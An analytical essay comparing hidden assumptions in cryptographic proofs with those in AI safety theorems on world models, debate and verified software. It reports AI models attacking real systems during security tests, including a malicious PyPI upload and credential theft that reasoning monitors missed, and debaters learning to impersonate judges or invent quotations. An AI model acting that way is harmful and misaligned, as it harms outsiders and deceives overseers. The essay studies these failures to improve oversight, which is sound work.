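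In the model used for the 2002 proof, the attacker submits a complete ciphertext and gets back either a message or a single error symbol. The model has no length field. A real server receives a stream of bytes, which the network may deliver in portions of any size, and it reacts before the message is complete. An attacker can exploit this even if all error messages are identical. The attacker prepares two messages that differ in one block, which starts with 32 zeros in one message and with the number 32 in the other. After the sender encrypts one of them, the attacker replays the encrypted block to the server, which closes the connection at once if the block starts with zeros and waits for more data if it starts with the number 32. Against one of the versions with a proof, this always reveals which message the sender encrypted.

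Paterson and Watson (2010) added the missing behaviour to the model in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*. Their receiver collects bytes in a buffer and uses the decrypted length to decide when a message is complete. They proved that SSH in *counter mode*, one of the repairs Bellare and colleagues had proposed, is secure in this model if the underlying cipher and authentication code are sound. Paterson and Watson pointed out that although counter mode had resisted the 2009 attack, the earlier proof gave no assurance that it would.

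### Counters that do not start at zero

Another false assumption went unnoticed until 2023. Each side of an SSH connection keeps counters that number the messages it sends and receives. The numbers are never sent over the network, but they are used to compute each message's authentication code, so the code fails to verify if an earlier message goes missing. In *Terrapin Attack*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023) noted that the 2002 paper and later proofs for newer SSH modes all assumed that both counters stand at 0 when encryption begins. The counters also include the unencrypted messages that set up the connection, and an attacker can insert extra ones.

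Suppose the server's first encrypted message has number 3. If the attacker slips one meaningless message to the client during the set-up, the client will expect number 4 instead. The attacker then deletes the server's first encrypted message. The next one has number 4, so the check succeeds and neither side notices. The deleted message may be the one that announces newer signature methods or a defence against timing attacks on keystrokes. In a scan of the internet, Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6 percent of SSH servers supported an affected mode and 63.2 percent preferred one.

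Engineers can make a false assumption of this sort true, here by resetting the counters when encryption begins, as the web's TLS protocol does. Theorists can instead drop the assumption. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) does this with a model in which the attacker sets the counters. Until then, nobody knew whether the modes that the 2023 attack did not break were secure or had only escaped that particular attack. In the model, AES-GCM, one of the newer modes, remains secure even if the attacker also chooses the messages. ChaCha20-Poly1305 and the three modes that encrypt first and then authenticate the ciphertext fail even if the attacker sees only ciphertext.

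### Model exploitation

Theorems about reward hacking also make assumptions about the environment. Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards in an MDP and treat its transition function T as exact. But many agents plan or train inside a *world model*, a simulator written by hand or learned from data by a network, and its transitions differ from the real ones.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and varies the transitions. Two transition functions T and T′ are *exploitable*, relative to a reward and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

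J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real world and T′ is the simulator, an agent that switches from π to π′ earns more reward in the simulator but less in the real world. This can happen even if the reward perfectly matches what the designers want.

Suppose a machine earns 1 point for every step it runs. On one setting it runs forever, and on the other it has a 1 percent chance of breaking down permanently at each step. The simulator swaps the two settings. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reliable setting is actually worth 100 points and the unreliable one 50.3. An agent trained in the simulator chooses the unreliable setting and loses about half the value, although no probability in the simulator is off by more than 0.01.

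Skalse and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over to this case. It compares two flat slices through a single ball of visit counts, but here each policy has one set of visit counts in the simulator and another in reality, so there is no common ball to slice. Value is also not linear in the transition probabilities. If the machine's chance of breaking down is 0, 1 or 2 percent, its value is 100, 50.3 or 33.6, and the middle value is far from halfway between the other two. Finally, rewards can be any numbers and can always be negated, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

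For agents with a memory, the coin-tossing argument still works, because in any environment the value of a coin toss between two policies is a weighted average of their values. For agents without a memory, the paper compares, at each policy, the change in action probabilities that raises value fastest in the simulator with the one that raises it fastest in reality. If the directions of these changes differ, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other, which is an exploit. If the directions coincide throughout some region, however small, the agreement extends to all policies, because value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The simulator and reality must then rank every pair of policies in the same order.

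On any set of policies that contains an open set, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or either the simulator or reality gives them all the same value. The result also covers the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of almost deterministic ones, and Theorem 1 is a special case of it.

When an agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy reward exists for nearly every list. The paper proves that transition functions have no such general guarantee. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step whatever the transitions are, one never earns it, and the third always falls in between. Every possible simulator therefore ranks the three correctly, so no unexploitable simulator can rank them differently. This result is weaker than it may sound, because no simulator in the example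 leads the agent to a worse policy. It doesn't show how often exploitation occurs on finite lists, and the paper leaves as an open question which conditions would rule it out.

### The safe horizon

A designer may not mind small errors of ranking. The paper calls two transition functions *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies satisfies both inequalities by more than ε. Whether this can happen depends on two further numbers. The model error δ is the largest amount by which the simulator can misjudge the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem follows in three steps:

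1. By a known result, the *simulation lemma*, a policy's value in the simulator differs from its real value by at most B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).
2. Suppose that reality prefers π to π′ by more than ε and the simulator prefers π′ to π by more than ε. Adding the two inequalities shows that the simulator's errors about the two policies total more than 2ε. Since neither error exceeds B, B must be larger than ε.
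3. So if B is at most ε, no such pair exists. Solving B = ε for h gives the *safe horizon*

H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

For example, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the root is √400 = 20 and H = ½ × (2 + 20) = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.909.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon if ε = 1 | Safe horizon if ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 25.4 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 73.7 |
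| 0.0001 | 101 | 227 |

For small errors, the safe horizon is close to √(ε/δ), so a horizon ten times longer requires a simulator about a hundred times as accurate. The machine with the swapped settings attains the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the simulator.

These figures are demanding for an agent that works on long tasks. Suppose it looks 1,000 steps ahead and its designers accept a loss of 1 percent of the largest possible value, or 10 points. The simulator's error must then stay below about 1 in 100,000 for every state and action. To be 95 percent confident that the simulator has not left out an event of that probability, a tester would have to try a single action in a single state about 300,000 times without seeing the event.

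A simulator that fails this standard may still do no harm. The paper compares the bound with the actual damage in two small exploitable examples with a horizon of 10. A simulator with an error of 0.81 misranked policies by at most 0.66 points, against a bound of 8.8. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but misranked policies by up to 4.35 points, against a bound of 8.5. The size of the error is a poor predictor of the damage because the damage depends heavily on where the error lies.

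### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers nonetheless want to base AI safety on world models. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for instance by capping the probability of some disaster. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

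Such a world model can allow for a range of transition probabilities instead of specifying a single simulator. A proof that covers the whole range holds wherever in it the true probabilities lie. The machine's owner could prove something useful from the premise that each setting has a breakdown chance of between 0 and 1 percent, without knowing which setting is the reliable one. But the range has to include the true probabilities, and the wider it is, the less anyone can prove.

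Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody can write such a model for the dangers that matter most. A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only if the symbols describe that world accurately. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with the rules, one would need detailed data on the present state of whatever the AI system might affect. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need a formal model of what it can do in a human body.

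Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023, disagreed. He argued that the rules are known, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models built on top of them. He added that designers can create systems whose safety is provable instead of having to verify whatever system they are given, and that AI systems would soon make proofs much easier to produce. This last point is central to his proposal with Tegmark. People would not have to understand or trust a powerful AI system if it supplied a proof with each of its designs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

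The argument from physics is the weakest of these. Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell or a city from the laws of particles. Engineers work with approximations that hold for particular materials and conditions, and they add safety margins for what the approximations leave out. An approximation can support a guarantee only if somebody can bound its error, as δ does in the safe-horizon theorem. That bound can rarely be derived from the fundamental laws.

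The argument from design is stronger, but it applies only to some properties. Programmers can prove that a control program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that depends only on the program. They can't prove that its requests will never crash a stranger's database without a formal description of the database, including its undiscovered bugs. When pressed, Omohundro described the goal as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI systems. This is more attainable, because designers can fully describe their own hardware and software, but an AI system could still cause harm by any route that does not pass through verified infrastructure.

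### ARIA's programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in the same direction. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA later cancelled a planned effort to train specialised models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that the effort no longer seemed worthwhile.

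By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million intended for training models now pays for tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between systems such as power grids and air traffic control. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects through its open call.

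Dalrymple also expects AI systems to find a proof checker harder to reward hack than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases, though these are only the cases in the model. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is developing ways for people to examine those specs and assumptions. It also plans monitors that compare observations with the world model while a system runs. The monitors can help only if a mismatch shows up in the observations and they interpret it correctly, and neither is certain.

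### The Anthropic incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret string. Anthropic had told the models in every prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misconfiguration in an environment run by its testing partner Irregular. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

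Suppose someone had proved that no policy could harm outsiders in these tests, assuming that nothing leaves the test network. Even a correct proof would not have applied to any of the seven runs. In the safe-horizon theorem, the world model would assign probability 0 to an outside connection that actually works, so δ is 1 if the connection is reliable. The formula then reduces to H = 1 + ε, and with a tolerance of 1 point the guarantee covers an effective horizon of two steps.

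The incidents also fit the definition of model exploitation if the true reward counts harm to outsiders. On an isolated network, attacking every machine within reach is better than giving up, because it may uncover the secret and hurts nobody, but on the real internet it is worse, because it can harm outsiders.

One might hope that a capable agent would notice the false premise and stop. The models had plenty of evidence, and they handled it differently:

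- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the two had the same name and the company was reachable.
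- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica of the whole internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on with the attack.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents it knew of at the time mainly to operational failure, because the models appeared to mistake real targets for simulated ones. It revised this view after further experiments. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and METR has agreed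 to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

The false premise also affected the safeguards. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated too. Anthropic also did not know at first in which runs the isolation had failed. Its initial search covered about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access but missed another set, which contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

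Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, and isolation is easier to enforce and test than most assumptions about the world. But some tests deliberately give the model internet access. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one such test. A guarantee for such a test would need a world model that includes other people's computers.

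## Assumptions about the judge

When a person or an AI model decides the reward, a theorem about training has to assume something about the judge. Several theorems treat the judge as an *oracle*, an imaginary black box that answers any question in a single step. Cryptographers have long used a different oracle to stand in for a hash function, and they have learned what can go wrong when engineers replace it with a real hash function.

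### Random oracles

A hash function is a fixed, public program that turns a message of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The string looks random but is fully determined by the message, and theorists struggle to write down everything a scheme needs from the function. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed replacing the function in proofs with a *random oracle*, which returns the result of 256 coin tosses for each new message and repeats that answer whenever the message recurs.

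This makes proofs easier because nobody can know anything about the hash of a message without querying the oracle, and because whoever runs the reduction can see the attacker's queries and choose the answers, as in the proof for Full Domain Hash. Engineers then replace the oracle with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway warned that the proof does not guarantee the security of the result, but it was easy to believe that any attack would have to exploit a flaw in the particular hash function.

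Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, disproved this. They constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version of the signature scheme takes any secure scheme and changes how the signer handles a message m:

1. The signer reads m as a computer program and runs it, with the text of m itself as input.
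2. The signer compares the program's output with the hash of m.
3. If they match, the signer publishes the secret key. Otherwise the signer signs m as usual.

With a random oracle, the hash of m is a fresh series of coin tosses, so any given program matches it with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ programs still has only a 2⁻¹⁷⁶ chance of obtaining the key. With a real hash function, the attacker submits the code of the hash function as the message. Run on its own text, this program outputs the hash of that text, which always matches. Switching to another hash function does not help, because that function has code too. (In the full construction, the attacker supplies a short proof of the program's output, so that the signer need not run a slow program.)

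A proof that relies on a random oracle can't alone show that a scheme has no trapdoor. Canetti and his co-authors could take any scheme and add a trapdoor that makes the signer publish its key, without weakening the scheme's proof. Defenders of random oracles usually answer that nobody would design such a signer. Looking back in 2015, Koblitz and Menezes found no evidence that a proof's reliance on a random oracle pointed to a real weakness in the scheme.

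### The attack of 2025

A standard proof system failed next. Such systems let someone who has run a long computation convince others of the result without making them repeat it. The checker usually sends random challenges. Suppose the prover claims that two polynomials of degree at most 100 are equal. The checker picks a random x from 2¹²⁸ possible values and compares the polynomials at x. Two different polynomials of this degree agree on at most 100 values of x, so a false claim almost never survives. This works only if the prover commits to the polynomials before learning x.

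The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the need for a live checker by deriving each challenge from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. This is sound if the hash function is modelled as a random oracle. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, noted that all earlier counterexamples were contrived, then attacked the transform as applied to GKR, a widely studied protocol. In outline, their attack uses a computation that contains the hash function, so it can work out the coming challenge c and produce a wrong output whose error is zero at c (for example, the polynomial x − c). The prover can then follow the rest of the protocol honestly, and the checker accepts. The attack works for every choice of hash function. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it does the same job but allows a false proof of any chosen output.

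The attack works only if the attacker chooses the program, or at least how it is written, and the program can compute the hash. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. Matthew Green takes the problem with idealised models more seriously. He writes in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that they can make cryptographers confident in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". The two views are compatible, because the attack does not threaten a system whose owners choose an ordinary program, but it does rule out a general theorem covering programs supplied by strangers.

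### Debate

Theorems about human judges treat the judge as an oracle whose answers count as correct. They require AI systems to be able to predict those answers, whereas a random oracle should be unpredictable to everyone.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training by *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge decides who won, and both systems train to win. Suppose one system, the prover, claims that 16,637 is prime. If it is not prime, it has a divisor between 2 and 129, which leaves 128 candidates. The prover splits the claim into two subclaims, that no number from 2 to 65 divides 16,637 and that no number from 66 to 129 does. The other system, the critic, picks the subclaim it disputes, and the prover splits that one again. After seven rounds, one candidate is left. A critic that knows 16,637 is 127 × 131 can steer the debate to 127,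 and the judge has only one division to check.

The 2018 theorem generalises this. With optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if the solution takes exponentially many steps. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

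An honest critic with limited computing power may know that a claim is false without knowing where the mistake is. For example, fast tests can show whether a number is prime without revealing its divisors. If the number is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, the critic can be sure that a divisor exists but still be unable to tell which half of the range of possible divisors contains it.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found the same problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The debater can build one by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, arguing that it supports the answer, and repeating the process. The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance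 of being wrong, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not consider the prime-number case a serious threat, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. The physics arguments worried them more, because they saw no clear difference between the honest and dishonest ones.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by requiring the prover to write out every step. In the example, the prover lists all 128 divisions, the critic points to one, and the judge checks it. An honest critic can find any mistake by going through the list.

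Their theorem covers any computation of T steps, including written instructions in which some steps call for human judgement. An honest debater needs about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. Competition matters here, because the classical theorems about checking a single prover fail when the computation consults a black box. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nonetheless constructs protocols with one prover for some computations of this kind.)

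A second version allows for people who disagree. The oracle answers yes with some probability, which the prover has to state. For instance, a prover reviewing the literature on caffeine and learning might reject a study, claiming that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with three quarters. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

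The number of judgements is fixed but can be large. It grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer can depend on small changes in the oracle's probabilities. Even for K = 1, the protocol as printed uses 192 × 150² × log 100 judgements, or about 20 million, to settle one disputed step. The machine-checked version of the theorem has different constants, so this figure is only a rough guide.

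The theorem guarantees that the debate reaches the conclusion people would reach by checking every step themselves. If most people would mistakenly see a flaw in a sound study, the honest prover has to reject it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors left open whether debate can work if the oracle answers some questions wrongly. The argument must also be written out in full, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far longer than the reasoning a model used.

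### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims but replaced the critic with an *estimator*, which only has to give probabilities. It begins by estimating how likely the main claim is to be true. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover bets that the estimator's existing probability for the current claim is too high or too low.
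2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. What these new probabilities imply for the current claim settles the bet.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of the new probabilities. The stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose the prover claims that 16,637 is prime, and pretend that both systems can tell this is false but neither can find the divisor. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and treats all 128 candidates as equally likely to be the divisor. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/2 to each half being free of divisors, 3/4 to each quarter, and 127/128 to each single candidate. These numbers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the intermediate bets. In the last round, the prover can bet that 127/128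 is too low. It then gains 1/128 in 127 cases out of 128 and loses 127/128 in the remaining case, so on average it earns nothing from the false claim, even though the estimator never found the divisor.

If the number is instead 16,633, which is prime, a dishonest estimator can give exactly the same probabilities, but the prover's last bet always succeeds and gains 1/128. Honesty is therefore rewarded, but only slightly. With 1,024 rounds of halving instead of seven, the gain would be 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which no training process could detect.

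The gain is small because a tiny error in each of many subclaims can overturn the whole claim. The theorem therefore requires a *stability* assumption. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρε. The split into "both halves are free of divisors" has ρ = 2, the worst possible value for a split into two.

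Other claims are more robust. Suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the 12 do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong studies among them is at most 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε. This split has ρ = 4, compared with a worst case of 12.

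For a debate with d levels of splitting, the main theorem has two parts:

- If the prover can answer every subquestion correctly and the splits are ρ-stable, an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover there is an estimator, with a limited amount of extra computing power, that holds the prover's average earnings to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the probability that the prover's answer is correct, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power.

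The second part does not need stability. An unstable argument for a true claim may lose, but making one for a false claim still brings no advantage. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, not that training will find it.

The prover therefore answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρ^(d+1) is 256, so for the prover to be right 95 percent of the time, each of the two conditions in the first part can fail on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 800 billion for twelve. Splitting a claim into many pieces of evidence can make it more stable, but it also quickly makes the bound too large to be useful.

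| Theorem | Conclusion | Cost to the judge | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | The right answer wins under optimal play | Polynomial time | Unlimited debaters; correct judge |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest side can beat any opponent | A fixed number of judgements, or one that grows with K² | Complete written argument; debaters that can predict the judge |
| Prover–estimator debate | The prover is usually right at equilibrium | One judgement per debate, but roughly ρ^d debates for a useful training signal | Answerable subquestions; stable splits; training that reaches equilibrium |

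### Allowing for some wrong answers

All three theorems assume that the judge's answers, or their probabilities, are correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The critic may then change the judge's answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If the debaters are unlimited, the prover wins only if its argument survives every such change.

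This protects against bounded errors but rejects many true claims. If the critic may change one answer in 100, it can declare one of the 128 candidates a divisor, so no number of this size can pass as prime. The claim about the drug would survive one changed study but not two.

People's error rate also depends on which questions are counted. Irving himself pointed out that people may be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose what to ask and could steer nearly every debate into that 1 percent. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anybody could measure ε when the true answers are unknown, and added that any one dispute may depend on a tiny share of all questions, so the critic could concentrate all the allowed errors there. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could check some answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until training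 stopped making progress and then lower it a little. That would keep the method usable, but it would not show that people's error rate is below ε.

### Experiments with judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). Even after a debate, people were not much more accurate than a coin toss, and far less accurate than an oracle.

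The effect varied across AI judges. Without any implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 (a change that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Earlier successes with human judges may also be overstated. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed some of them in *Confirmation Bias* and found that the judges probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

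The debaters in these experiments had not trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The reward was the share of the judge's eight independent verdicts that favoured the model. Only the researchers saw the true answers.

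Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, doing so in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete and later in almost all of them. When a critic trained alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed about as informative as before, and accuracy did not collapse.

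| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as reward | 77.3% |

Honest answers won even when Kenton and colleagues told the model to answer wrongly. The model learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems because that was the easier way to win.

However, the critic did not become honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations even under a word limit, though letting the prover reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the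 rules restrict them.

Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, saw a similar exploit with Qwen3-30B as both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as judge. After about 50 training steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in its final turn, when the prover could no longer answer. The prover's accuracy still rose. These results come from a single training run for each protocol, on fairly easy problems.

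In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used the prover–estimator protocol to train language models on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theorem's assumptions.

### Noise or a fault?

If a judge's errors are random, they do little damage. Image classifiers can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, because the random labels cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad answer 20 percent of the time, with each verdict independent of the others, a majority of 25 verdicts would accept it about once in 2,700 cases.

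Suppose instead that the judge always accepts a particular 20 percent of bad answers and always rejects the rest. Taking 25 verdicts on an answer then gives the same result as taking one. An agent that tries ten bad answers at random has an 89 percent chance of finding one that the judge accepts, and training will then reinforce that answer. The overall error rate before training is the same in both cases.

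Some evidence supports the first picture, at least for people. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result of any method they tried. Groups of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than groups of three. In groups of copies of one model, judges gave up a correct minority view more often (25.8 percent) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7 percent). Mixed groups showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that copies of the same model share many of their errors.

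There is also some evidence that AI judges err in a consistent direction. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70 percent of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even an unbiased judge would make mostly such errors if most of the answers were wrong.

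The training experiments are more informative. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts, which should have removed much of any random error, but the model still learned to mislead the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts more generally that optimisation will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Training can still succeed when an optimiser finds a fault in the judge. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic's harsh language made the judge reject correct solutions, yet the prover continued to improve. This was probably because the language lowered the scores of good and bad solutions alike, so good ones still scored higher. For the same reason, tampering is harmless under decoupled approval if it adds the same amount to every score. Impersonating the judge is more dangerous because it raises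 the score of a wrong answer.

More debate may reduce the problem. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the answers that weak judges scored highest, and found that more rounds of debate made this selection less likely to exploit the judges' mistakes. Optimising the critic as well made no clear difference in their experiments, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it trained with the prover.

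On balance, a theorem that assumes a judge's errors are random or unbiased describes the judge better before a model has trained against it than after. Defenders of random oracles can point out that somebody has to design a strange program to exploit the gap between the oracle and the hash function that replaces it. But nobody has to design an exploit for a debate judge, because training rewards the debater for whatever persuades the judge.

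## From the theorem to the trained network

Even if a theorem about reward hacking models the environment and the judge correctly, it may not apply to the system that runs. The theorem covers policies with certain properties, and the trained network may not have them. Ordinary software has a smaller gap of the same kind, between a verified program and the computer that executes it, and researchers have studied the failures that result.

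### Bugs in verified programs

In early 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib, a library for compressing data, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for checking proofs. They then proved the new version, lean-zip, correct. "Not tested. Proved," wrote Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

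*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case an agent that knew about the proofs gave up early. The agent mainly used *fuzzing*, running a program on vast numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In 105.8 million runs, it found no memory fault in the verified code but two bugs in the code around it.

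One bug was in the ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive lists the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the listed size against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashes the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. But it adds them as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a whole file into them. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug. The runtime is part of the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof about a program to apply when the program runs.

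The theorem above could not have ruled out either bug, because it covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand. The clean result for the verified code is also weaker evidence that proofs help than it looks, because Lean's type system prevents most memory faults even in programs that nobody has proved anything about.

Better evidence comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three verified systems in which several servers store the same data and have to stay consistent although servers crash and messages go missing. They found 16 bugs:

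| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk, with its libraries and runtime | 11 | A server discards its old backup before it has safely written the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | The system still passes verification after someone disables its protection against executing a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The prover comes with incompatible libraries and fails to start |

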